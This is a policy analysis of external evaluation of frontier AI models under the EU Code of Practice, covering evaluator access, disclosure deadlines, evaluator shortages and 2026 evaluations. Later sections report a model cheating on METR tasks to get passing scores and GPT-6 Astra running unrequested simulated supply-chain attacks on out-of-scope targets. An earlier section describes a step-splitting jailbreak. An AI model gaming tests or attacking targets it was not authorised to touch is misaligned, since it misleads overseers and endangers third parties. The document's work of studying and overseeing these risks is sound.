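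These examples involve only one evaluator and one provider. They may also make approval clauses look less harmful than they are, because an evaluator might not be free to say that a provider had blocked its report.

Evaluators also limit what they say publicly. In a February post on protecting confidential information, METR (2026) says that its staff should use only public information when commenting on AI companies. It also warns them that confirming METR lacks access to something can reveal information. These rules help METR keep companies' trust, but when METR says nothing, the public may be unable to tell whether a company refused access or was never asked.

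A better contract would let the provider remove specific trade secrets and dangerous details within a fixed period, but give it no say over the conclusions. It would also let the evaluator state that something was removed and why. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a useful model for handling later changes to a review, since METR published both the original and updated versions, with an appendix on the differences.

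### Access under Measure 3.5

After release, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the following for each systemic risk:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to that risk
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and its chains of thought where available

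"Free" most naturally means free of charge. The signatory can provide access through a remote interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the parameters. Customers can already pay to use most released models, so evaluators benefit mainly from access to the chains of thought and the least restricted version.

Signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures can differ for each kind of access. For example, a provider might give 200 researchers access to the released version but only ten access to the helpful-only version. Measure 3.5 doesn't repeat the requirement that evaluators be "adequately qualified", so a provider could accept a talented student who would not qualify to evaluate the model before release.

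| Issue | Evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Testing after release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The provider explains its choice to the AI Office | Evaluators apply under published criteria |
| Failure to find evaluators | Exempts a provider that searched early | No exemption |
| Provider's use of test data | No storage or analysis without permission | Only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, with no training on the data without permission |
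| Retaliation | No express promise | A promise with five conditions |
| Delay to publication | Depends on the contract | Normally no more than 30 business days |

The rule on test data lets a provider start fixing a flaw before the evaluators finish their report. It could also let the provider block the evaluators' exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Such a filter might not count as training the model, so evaluators should hold back some prompts for a retest.

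A model that is similarly safe or safer for a given risk is exempt from this duty and from outside evaluation before release. If the provider wrongly classifies a model this way, it may exclude the people most likely to notice the mistake. Researchers can still test the model as ordinary customers, or without the provider's help if they can download it.

### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Suing a researcher would be legal retaliation, and closing her account would be technical retaliation. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

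- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law and, if they do come across such data, collect only what they need, don't spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety and security
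- do not use their findings to threaten the provider, its users or others in the value chain
- follow the provider's public procedure for responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities

The references to intention protect a researcher who crashes a server by accident. Telling a provider when the findings will appear is not a threat if the date follows a policy agreed in advance. The condition on public safety is vaguer, and a provider might try to use it against someone who publishes a working method of attack. But the condition covers what evaluators do with their access, so it applies more clearly to dangerous testing than to publication.

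The promise doesn't clearly cover commercial retaliation. If a provider stopped hiring a firm for paid evaluations after the firm published something critical, that wouldn't be legal or technical action in the ordinary sense. Evaluators also aren't parties to the Code, so they probably couldn't enforce the promise in court and would have to complain to the AI Office. A provider could let evaluators enforce the promise by repeating it in its access agreement.

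The disclosure procedure must bar the provider from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The procedure may allow a longer period only where this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

### One disclosure from discovery to publication

Suppose a university team has access to a provider's latest model under Measure 3.5. On Monday 25 January 2027, it finds that the model sometimes writes working attack code for factory control systems if a user splits the request into small, innocent-looking steps. The helpful-only version writes the same code immediately, so the team concludes that the model already had the ability and the safeguards failed to block it.

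The team spends a week confirming the result, using only its own practice machines. The method works in 3 per cent of attempts. On 1 February, the team sends the provider the prompts, the success rate and its intended publication date.

Without the success rate, the provider may dismiss the report. At a 2024 workshop covered by Stanford HAI, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, stressed that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes their harms harder to pin down than ordinary software flaws. If the provider tries the team's method 50 times, it has a 22 per cent chance of seeing no successes. With 200 attempts, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

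The 30 business days run from 1 February, even if the provider takes a week to reproduce the problem. Ignoring public holidays, they end on 15 March. By 26 February the provider has added a new safeguard, and the team finds that its method no longer works. The provider must also decide whether the finding undermines its case that the risk was acceptable. If it does, the provider must update its Model Report. On 16 March, the team publishes a description of the weakness and the method's success rates before and after the new safeguard, but leaves out the prompts.

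The case is harder if the provider has no repair by 15 March and asks for more time. Samwald and colleagues set no maximum for an extension and name nobody to settle a dispute, so a provider could exaggerate the danger to avoid embarrassment. The most sensible reading is that an extension covers only the details that would increase the risk. The team could then report on time that the safeguards had failed and publish the method later. Even that report would tell attackers that a weakness exists, which might justify waiting if the weakness were easy to find.

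The same trick may work on other companies' models. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that it is unclear whom to inform when a flaw in a model also affects the companies that build on it. The Code's procedure deals with a single signatory, so the team might have to notify several companies and work to several deadlines.

### Evaluators engaged before release

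The promise not to retaliate probably doesn't protect evaluators whom a provider engages under Appendix 3.5. It appears in Measure 3.5, which deals with monitoring after release, and refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those who received access under that measure. Appendix 3.5 repeats the measure's offer of help to smaller companies but not the promise.

The rules on test data also suggest that there are two separate schemes. If the protections in Measure 3.5 covered every outside evaluator, its looser data rule would presumably cover them too. A provider could then analyse test runs that Appendix 3.5 bars it from analysing without permission. An evaluator could still argue that both provisions use the same defined term and aim to find systemic risks, but the narrower reading of Measure 3.5 fits the text better.

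Measure 8.3, on risk culture, may help these evaluators somewhat. It lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that the signatory doesn't retaliate "in any form" against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired while working for it. These people could include hired evaluators, and the examples of retaliation include ending a contract and taking legal action. But non-retaliation is only an example of good practice, and the wording reads most naturally as protecting people who go to the authorities rather than the press.

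A firm that has tested a model before release could apply for access afterwards, repeat its tests on the released version and publish those results under Measure 3.5. It would have to avoid relying on confidential information from the first tests, which is difficult once its staff know where to look. The firm should therefore use its original contract to seek permission to retest and publish.

### Have signatories opened these programmes?

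A limited search found no selection criteria published by any signatory under Measure 3.5. It may have missed some, and a signatory whose models are all similarly safe or safer for every risk would not need any. For the others, compliance should be easy to check because the Code requires them to publish the criteria.

Other kinds of outside testing don't replace this access. In its 2025 account, OpenAI describes inviting experts to run evaluations, review its methods or try the model on tasks from their own field. It offers to pay all of them and gives some of them helpful-only versions or chains of thought. These experts get valuable access, but this is not a scheme that any researcher can apply to under published criteria. OpenAI also mentions support for external testing and clearer evaluation standards in its account of its European commitments, but both could exist without such a scheme.

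Bug bounties and support for independent research are not enough on their own either. Samwald and colleagues list both as examples of ways to monitor a released model, but describe access for external evaluators as a separate duty.

A signatory also has to make sure that its ordinary terms of service don't prevent this testing. If the terms forbid customers to bypass safeguards, they need an exception for approved evaluators, whose job includes bypassing them. The signatory should also tell its misuse-detection team about these evaluators. Otherwise an automated system might suspend an evaluator for sending dangerous prompts, even though nobody meant to retaliate.

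### How much should evaluators publish?

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), recommends maximising transparency by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. UK AISI reports that evaluators in an international discussion saw a tension between being open about methods and limiting the spread of concerning capabilities, and did not settle what to share.

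Evaluators can usually publish the version tested, the number of attempts, the success rate and the access they were given, which help readers judge the result. Working prompts, laboratory instructions and attack code mostly help people repeat the harm, so evaluators can usually give these only to the provider, the AI Office and a second evaluator who can check the result. This works less well when the finding alone would help an attacker, for example by identifying the only public model that can design a nerve agent. The provider may then need to fix or withdraw the model before anyone publishes.

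Evaluators who withhold information should say whether the reason is danger or commercial secrecy, since a danger may pass once the provider fixes the model, while a trade secret can last for years. The cut that OpenAI requested from METR's review protected a confidential draft, so public safety would have been a poor justification for it.

Many speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted legal "safe harbours", which protect people who test AI systems in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, argued that existing protections for software testers need to cover other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. This matters for harmful manipulation, because a study of whether a model can change people's votes is not a security test. Measure 3.5 goes further in one respect, since its promise covers every systemic risk, but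 it binds only the signatory, so a prosecutor or another company could still take action. Geiger also said that examples of research abandoned for fear of liability would help the case for reform, which suggests that campaigners had few to offer.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosure" at the same workshop. It adapts the way software researchers report vulnerabilities and includes a process for settling disputes. The Code needs a similar process for disputes over extensions beyond 30 business days. The AI Office could ask the provider for its evidence of danger, hear from the evaluator and give an opinion within a week. Measure 3.5 does not expressly empower the Office to order either side to comply, but a provider that ignored its opinion would struggle to claim later that the delay was "exceptionally necessary".

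## Are there enough evaluators, and what if none can be found?

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, exempts a provider from independent external evaluation of a risk if it can't appoint a qualified, independent evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. The appendix's only example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that uses the exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

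*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a paper from the think tank interface, had proposed something very similar four months earlier. Outside assessment would be the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. Soder and Oueslati argued that this would suit a young field while giving new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. Their argument is a good reason for the AI Office to read the exemption strictly. If providers can use it easily, evaluators have less reason to hire, and the shortage will last longer.

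### What counts as a failed search

The exemption depends on whether the provider managed to appoint an evaluator, so a provider could try to make sure nobody accepts. It could offer five days' access through an ordinary customer account, pay nothing and insist on approving every publication. It could also open the call three weeks before launch, or reject every applicant as unqualified.

The word "early" in the Code is the best protection against a late search. The Code gives no date, but a search is hardly early if a successful applicant would not have time to do the work. On the release calendar set out earlier, the provider would have to open its call about 50 business days before the planned launch. The Future of Life Institute paraphrases the exemption as applying when a provider cannot secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts". This omits the requirement to search early, since a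 provider could make a reasonable effort in the last month and still be too late.

Calls that offer unattractive terms are harder to rule out. Appendix 3.5 doesn't expressly require the call to offer good terms, but it does require the provider to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources. An evaluation on worse terms would not satisfy the Code, so an evaluator's refusal of those terms is no evidence of whether anyone would have accepted a proper offer. The AI Office could reasonably decide that such a call doesn't count as a search. The Code is weakest on payment, since it sets no fee and doesn't say who pays. Its closest requirement is "adequate staffing", which few evaluators could meet if a provider offered 20,000 euros for work that costs 200,000.

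The duty to notify evaluators promptly is vague too, because the Code doesn't say what the provider must tell them. The most sensible reading is that a provider must tell evaluators it wants to use them as soon as it has identified them, so that they can reserve staff. If a provider shortlists a firm in March but doesn't write to it until June, after the firm's team has taken other work, the provider has caused its own search to fail.

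A provider that finds no outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report. A convincing justification would include the text of the call, the date it opened, a list of everyone the provider approached and the reason each one declined. The best-known specialists in any one risk are few enough for a provider to write to all of them. A provider that only posted a notice on its website would struggle to show that it had searched properly. The AI Office can ask the evaluators for their accounts and demand documents from the provider. Its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

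The exemption's wording doesn't clearly cover an evaluator who accepts the work and withdraws halfway through. Read literally, the exemption doesn't apply, because the provider did appoint someone. The provider would then have to find a replacement, so it would be sensible to keep a second candidate in reserve.

### Judging a risk without outsiders

A provider with a genuine exemption must still make up for the missing evidence. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, its safety margin must account for possible weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The provider could use that past accuracy to set the size of the margin.

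For example, a provider might treat a model as entering the next cyber-risk tier when it solves 50 per cent of a set of tasks. Its own team gets the new model to 43 per cent. On the provider's last three models, outside evaluators got scores 4, 6 and 8 points higher than the internal team did. Without outside evaluators this time, a careful provider would add at least 8 points, bringing the score to at least 51 per cent. It would then treat the model as having reached the tier and need that tier's safeguards before release. A provider that has never used outside evaluators has no such record, so it has less basis for choosing a small margin.

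The Code sets no minimum for this adjustment, so a provider could mention the uncertainty in one sentence and change nothing. But the provider must describe its safety margins in the Model Report, where the AI Office could compare them with those for models that external evaluators tested.

The exemption is also temporary. Providers must usually repeat the full assessment of their most capable models every six months. An exempt provider would then have to search for evaluators again, because it would have no earlier outside evaluation to reuse.

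### How many evaluators are there?

In November 2026 the AI Office was still asking whether to create public tiers of evaluators, so there is no official list from which to count them. Attendance numbers for its workshops are the figures most likely to give a misleading idea of how many evaluators there are.

More than 70 organisations took part in the December 2024 workshop. According to Werner (2024), in *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*, applicants had to be registered organisations or university groups with proven experience, and submit abstracts of published work. Submissions closed on 8 December and invitations were due on 11 December, leaving three days for the final reviews. The topics included discrimination, privacy and disinformation as well as weapons and cyber-attacks. A group could therefore have attended because of a good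 paper on biased outputs, even if it couldn't test whether a model would help with nerve agents. The published conditions didn't mention secure systems or independence from providers. The European Commission's *O Serviço IA da UE organiza um seminário presencial* describes the network that grew out of the workshop as a mixture of research institutions, industry and government bodies.

The European Commission selected 20 organisations for the July 2026 workshop. Under its call, prominent white papers could be enough to qualify, so the 20 could include a think tank that had never tested a model but not a specialist firm that missed the nine-day application window. The Office was also choosing participants for a discussion, so it didn't need to include every competent evaluator. The fall from 70 to 20 therefore doesn't mean that 50 organisations left the field or failed a test.

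Few organisations are known for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a "small number" of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples. Its government examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. METR and Apollo Research concentrate on loss of control, SecureBio on biology and Irregular on cyber offence. None of the four specialises in harmful manipulation or nuclear risk. Other candidates include Redwood Research, Faculty and the Capgemini consortium, but a provider looking for an experienced specialist in one risk may have only two or three to choose from.

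There are few public figures on how much work these organisations can take on, but METR's output gives a rough idea. METR is one of the field's best-known evaluators and has produced 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, or a little over four a year. It also spends time on research, and could probably do more evaluations now that it has far more money.

### How much work does the requirement create?

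The calculation below estimates yearly demand in a low and a high case. The number of providers comes from the Code's chairs, who wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. The 20 working days in the low case come from an example in the Code. The other inputs are assumptions.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5 | 15 |
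| Models per provider a year that need outside evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| Risks evaluated per model | 3 | 4 |
| People per evaluation | 3 | 6 |
| Working days per evaluation | 20 | 40 |
| **Evaluations a year** | **30** | **240** |
| **Person-days a year** | **1,800** | **57,600** |
| **Full-time evaluators (220 days a year each)** | **8** | **262** |

The high case is 32 times the low one. The number of evaluations accounts for a factor of eight, and their size and length for a factor of four. The full-time figures are too low in practice because evaluators also have to develop new tests, find clients and write up their work. If they spent half their time on evaluations, the range would be about 16 to 524 people.

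A more likely case might have ten providers with two models each, three risks per model, and teams of four working for 30 days. That gives 60 evaluations and 7,200 person-days a year, or about 33 people working on evaluations full time, or 65 working on them half time. At METR's past rate of publication, 60 evaluations would take about 14 similar organisations, compared with seven in the low case and 56 in the high case. The present supply therefore looks roughly adequate for the low case, if each organisation could cover any risk, and far too small for the high one.

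A provider can fail to find an evaluator even in a year when evaluators have plenty of free time overall, for two reasons. First, evaluators can't switch freely between risks, so spare capacity in cyber offence doesn't help a provider that needs a virologist. Second, releases come in clusters. Two biology teams could together carry out 22 evaluations of 20 days each in a year, more than twice the number that five providers with two models each would need. But if four of those providers planned to launch in the same month, two of them would find both teams busy.

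Demand could also grow for a reason largely unrelated to risk. The chairs warned that hundreds of models may exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, although many would be well behind the most advanced models. A small provider with such a model may lack a suitable reference model and so be unable to use the other exemption.

### Who else wants the same people?

The AI Office is one of the customers competing for evaluators. In 2025 it issued a tender worth 9 million euros for help assessing systemic risks (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). Five of the tender's six parts cover the four specified risks and wider social risks. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists tasks that include workshops on risk scenarios and the development of evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This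 money builds expertise, but contractors presumably can't reuse the private tools when they work for providers.

The Office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Commission has appointed 60 experts to its scientific panel for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Panel members must stay independent of every AI provider, so any who could work as evaluators will probably have to turn down paid work from providers during their term.

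The British government buys similar skills. Its science and technology department, DSIT, planned a 19.5 million pound agreement with suppliers of frontier AI evaluations, testing and human studies in fields including chemistry, biology and cyber. It also awarded a contract for the work described in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). So even a government institute with its own technical staff needs outside help.

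New American commitments will add to demand, though mostly for audits rather than model evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with it. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Auditors can do much of this work by reading documents and interviewing staff, so an accounting or law firm could handle it with a few technical specialists. If all 15 providers in the high case had one such audit a year, there would be 15 audits, compared with 240 model evaluations. The audits may still draw experienced evaluators into large firms that pay better.

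Embedding evaluators inside AI companies could have a larger effect on how many are available. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this in September 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An evaluator who spends a full year inside one company can't do the eleven 20-day evaluations that would otherwise fit into that year.

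### Where the shortages are

Few biologists are also skilled at testing models, but much of the work of developing biological evaluations doesn't require security clearance, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. For instance, evaluators can learn a lot from how well a model troubleshoots an ordinary laboratory method. But good tests are expensive to build. DSIT put the value of one project to develop chemistry and biology evaluations at £950,000.

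Clearance matters far more for nuclear risk. Some people in private companies can obtain it, but Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas. The Code permits "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which evaluators test the model on harmless problems that require similar skills. Only someone with clearance can check how well these problems match the classified ones, so a private firm might run the test but would still need a government body to validate it.

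Of the four risks, cyber offence should be the easiest to find evaluators for, but relatively few commercial network testers know how to elicit a model's full ability or build a closed practice network that resembles a well-defended one. Ordinary clients also compete for their time.

Testing for manipulation is limited more by a shortage of methods than of people. Universities employ many social scientists who study persuasion, but the most direct test needs many volunteers. Suppose the reference model changes the minds of 30 per cent of the people who talk to it, and a new model changes 35 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, evaluators need about 1,400 volunteers for each model. Recruiting 2,800 people, getting ethical approval and analysing the conversations would be difficult in 20 business days. A study in English may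 also be a poor guide to the model's effect on people who speak Polish or Greek. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes auditing as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced settings, which makes it less likely that evaluators will cover all 24 of the EU's official languages.

Pay limits the supply of evaluators for every risk. The Code's chairs called the market for world-class experts willing to work in government "extremely tight". They praised the UK's institute for offering much more than normal government pay, speeding up recruitment and sending people to California to find candidates. It hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When a public institute hires from AI companies, the number of independent evaluators grows, but it does not grow when the institute hires from a small evaluation non-profit.

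Computing power is a smaller problem during an evaluation, since the provider has to supply enough of it. Evaluators also need it beforehand, to build their tests and try them on other models. A new organisation has to pay for that before it has any clients.

### Ways to ease the shortage

Public money is the most direct remedy. Soder and Oueslati propose grants, competitions and larger government evaluation teams. At an assumed full cost of 150,000 euros per person per year, the AI Office's 9 million euros would pay for 60 person-years of work, enough to meet nearly two years of demand in the middle case above. But that money buys work for the Office, so grants to evaluators who serve providers would need additional funding. Thurnherr and colleagues note that grants encourage new organisations and experimental methods but allow less control over quality. Pooled industry money, which Koivula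 and Tlaie propose mainly to protect independence, could also pay for training and computing.

Neither kind of funding works quickly. One of the Code's indicative qualifications is three years of relevant work, so a graduate hired in late 2026 wouldn't meet it until late 2029. Funding experienced biologists to learn about models, or security testers to learn elicitation, would produce qualified people sooner.

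Sharing test infrastructure would let the available evaluators do more. The Code encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and public institutes have begun to test together. The AI Office was one of three members of an international network that ran cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A common practice network or a standing panel of volunteers would spare each evaluator from setting up its own. If this cut the high case from 40 days per evaluation to 25, yearly demand would fall from 57,600 person-days to 36,000. But every evaluator would share the same blind spots, and one leak could spoil the test for all of them. Evaluators could reduce both risks by sharing the equipment and keeping their own tasks secret.

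Mutual recognition would let several regulators use the same evaluation. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary of who tested which version of a model, with what access, elicitation methods and statistics. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether to accept the result without ordering another test. A foreign institute can already serve as an evaluator under the Code, but institutes choose what they test. UK AISI said it focused in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, so a smaller provider may get no help from it. An institute may also be unable to share findings that draw on national-security information.

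Accreditation doesn't train new evaluators, and a slow or expensive scheme would shrink the supply at first. Christoph suggests a light process that a new evaluator could finish within six months. Accreditation would ease scarcity mainly by letting providers find evaluators on a public register. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies also broker relationships between evaluators and AI companies. If the register listed evaluators' availability, the failed-search exemption would be much easier to check. For example, if a provider claimed that nobody was available to test for cyber offence in a month when three accredited firms were free, the AI Office could ask why it hadn't appointed one of them.

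Automation can save the most time where software can run the tasks and a model can mark the results. Suppose a loss-of-control test produces 10,000 records of a model's work, and the model tries to sabotage the task in 20 of them. An automated marker that catches 90 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would leave people with about 218 records to read. It would miss two cases, and an evaluator would have to check a random sample of the unflagged records to estimate how many it had missed. If the marker were the provider's own model, it might also share the tested model's flaws. Automation saves less time in manipulation studies, which need human volunteers, and it can't replace the expert who decides what counts as a dangerous answer about a pathogen.

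The Commission could also reduce demand for evaluators. The chairs suggested raising the computing threshold, or giving providers a quick way to show that a model above it isn't among the most advanced. Either change would help much sooner than training new evaluators would, but the Commission would have to avoid exempting a small model with dangerous abilities.

The AI Office already receives information that could help evaluators and providers plan for periods when many models are released at once. Providers often notify the Office about new models before training starts, and signatories' safety frameworks include estimates of when their models will reach higher risk tiers. The Office could combine these dates into an anonymous forecast, for example that four providers are likely to need biology evaluators next spring. Evaluators could then hire the specialists they will need, and providers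 could book evaluations early.

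## What have providers and the AI Office done so far?

Outside evaluators tested several leading models in 2026, but the public record is limited and mainly covers OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, the AI Office began asking companies how they use such evaluators. By late November it had received their replies but had not announced a finding against any of them.

### Outside evaluations on the public record

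A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail. Neither a dash nor "none identified" means that the provider is hiding something.

| Provider and model | Evaluator and date | Risk | Access | Days | Before release? | Public report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, June | Loss of control | Some non-public information | — | — | Yes |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biological | — | 4 (5 agreed) | Yes | Working conditions; findings — |
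| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, reported in September | Cyber offence, loss of control | Pre-release version without cyber filters | — | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR, March | Loss of control | — | — | — | Estimate only |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, September | Loss of control | Arranged with Anthropic | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: leading internal models | METR, February to March | Loss of control | Models, raw chains of thought, details of monitoring | — | Not tied to a release | Yes, minus details that companies removed |
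| Google: named Gemini releases | None identified | — | — | — | — | — |
| xAI | None identified | — | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral AI | None identified | — | — | — | — | — |

METR carried out four of the six evaluations, so what is publicly known depends heavily on one organisation's interests and willingness to publish. Only SecureBio's row includes a number of days, which is four, compared with 20 in the Code's example.

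Meta, which refused to sign the Code, appears in the table because it took part in METR's study of internal AI agents. Two signatories, xAI and Mistral AI, have no entry. This difference does not show that Meta complies better than they do, because METR's study did not assess a particular model for release, and signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office without publishing them. Either company could have had a confidential evaluation, used one of the two exemptions or released no model that required a new evaluation.

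The table also can't show how many of these evaluations count towards Appendix 3.5. A provider may rely on an evaluator's work in its Model Report without telling the public. It may also treat a test as useful research and rely on a different evaluator to comply with the Code.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June evaluation, METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone. This matters for loss of control because a model that can work unaided for longer can do more before anyone notices a problem.

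METR measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this hard to measure because it sometimes cheated, trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. The earlier figure of about 11 hours of human work counts those attempts as failures, and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

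In a small example with invented success rates, one scoring decision can change the result by a factor of about 25. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the model's odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length.

| Treatment of cheating | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Resulting time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 85% | 43% | About 11 hours |
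| Success | 95% | 82% | About 300 hours |

In the first row, the curve crosses 50 per cent between the two measured points. In the second, it is still far above 50 per cent at 16 hours, so the estimate comes from extending the curve well beyond the data. Lowering the second row's 82 per cent to 81 would cut its estimate from about 300 hours to about 235, while a one-point change in the first row's 43 per cent would move its estimate by only about half an hour.

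METR had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so little can be read into the exact value of 270 hours. The 11-hour estimate may be too low, because it counts every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure, even though the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

If a provider had set its next loss-of-control tier at 40 hours, a normal working week, one of METR's two estimates would put the model above that threshold and the other below it. Under the Code's requirement to allow for uncertainty, the provider would then have reason to treat the model as having reached the tier, at least until someone ran longer tasks that were harder to cheat on. The cheating also matters because a model's tendency to evade its instructions is part of the risk METR was studying.

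The result covers software work only and says little about biology or persuasion.

### UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets it had no permission to attack. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust.

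Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The test ran in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous use) switched off. It provides evidence about two of the specified risks. The completed attack shows a capability for cyber offence and, because nobody requested it, a tendency relevant to loss of control.

Astra's rate was between four and five times that of its predecessor. The weight this comparison deserves depends partly on the number of runs. If AISI had run each model 48 times, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by its predecessor, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 8 to 38 percentage points. Astra would almost certainly be worse in that simulation, but the size of the gap would be quite uncertain.

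The rates don't measure how often Astra would attack a real supplier. A simulated company may have weaker defences than a real one, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave more recklessly because it thinks it can't cause harm, or better because it suspects a test. AISI could learn more by varying how realistic the simulation looks and checking whether the rate changes.

Switching off the classifiers was reasonable for measuring the model's own tendencies, but the results don't show how well the released product would prevent the same behaviour. A filter that looks only for malicious requests would have little to detect, because the user's request was innocent. A filter that also monitors the model's actions would be more likely to catch the behaviour. An evaluator would need to repeat the runs with the filters on to measure the difference.

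### Risks with little outside testing

Loss of control has the most public coverage, mainly because METR specialises in it. The AISI findings cover cyber offence. SecureBio's shortened work on biology is the only listed evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. None of the listed evaluations was mainly about harmful manipulation.

This pattern partly reflects what evaluators can publish. A time-horizon estimate gives an attacker almost no help, but a detailed account of a model's mistakes in weapons chemistry might be useful to one. Government specialists may also have tested nuclear risk in secret. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation in the case of manipulation, because a study could publish its success rates without showing how to manipulate people. The shortage of methods and the need for many volunteers are more likely reasons.

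An outside evaluation of one risk can also make a model look better tested than it is. At least two outside evaluators tested Astra, but none is known to have measured whether the model could change the beliefs of large numbers of people. Under the Code, OpenAI would need a separate evaluator or an exemption for that risk, and the public can't tell which applied.

### Effects on release decisions

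It isn't publicly clear whether any of these evaluations changed a decision to release a model. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and AISI's findings appeared 25 days later. But AISI had tested a pre-launch version, so OpenAI may have known the results in time to act on them.

METR's study of internal agents was not tied to a particular release that it could have influenced. In the other cases, a provider might have added a safeguard or restricted access after a private conversation with the evaluators. Outsiders would see only the finished product, with no earlier version to compare it with.

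The AI Office could test whether evaluators influenced a provider's launch plan by asking for the version from before they reported and the final version. If the evaluators reported a worrying result and the plan did not change, the provider would have to explain why its existing safeguards were good enough. A changed plan would be better evidence of influence than a statement in the Model Report that the provider had "considered" the findings.

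### The AI Office's first information requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on providers' cooperation. It received information from them and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. Access to models also depended on negotiation. The Decoder reported talks about giving EU bodies access to an OpenAI model, though the Commission had not yet decided at the time which bodies would get it. It described cooperation with Anthropic as more difficult, but Agence Europe reported that Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model.

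Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler's law firm represents providers before the EU authorities and two reports published on 26 August already described the requests as sent. Those reports are Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

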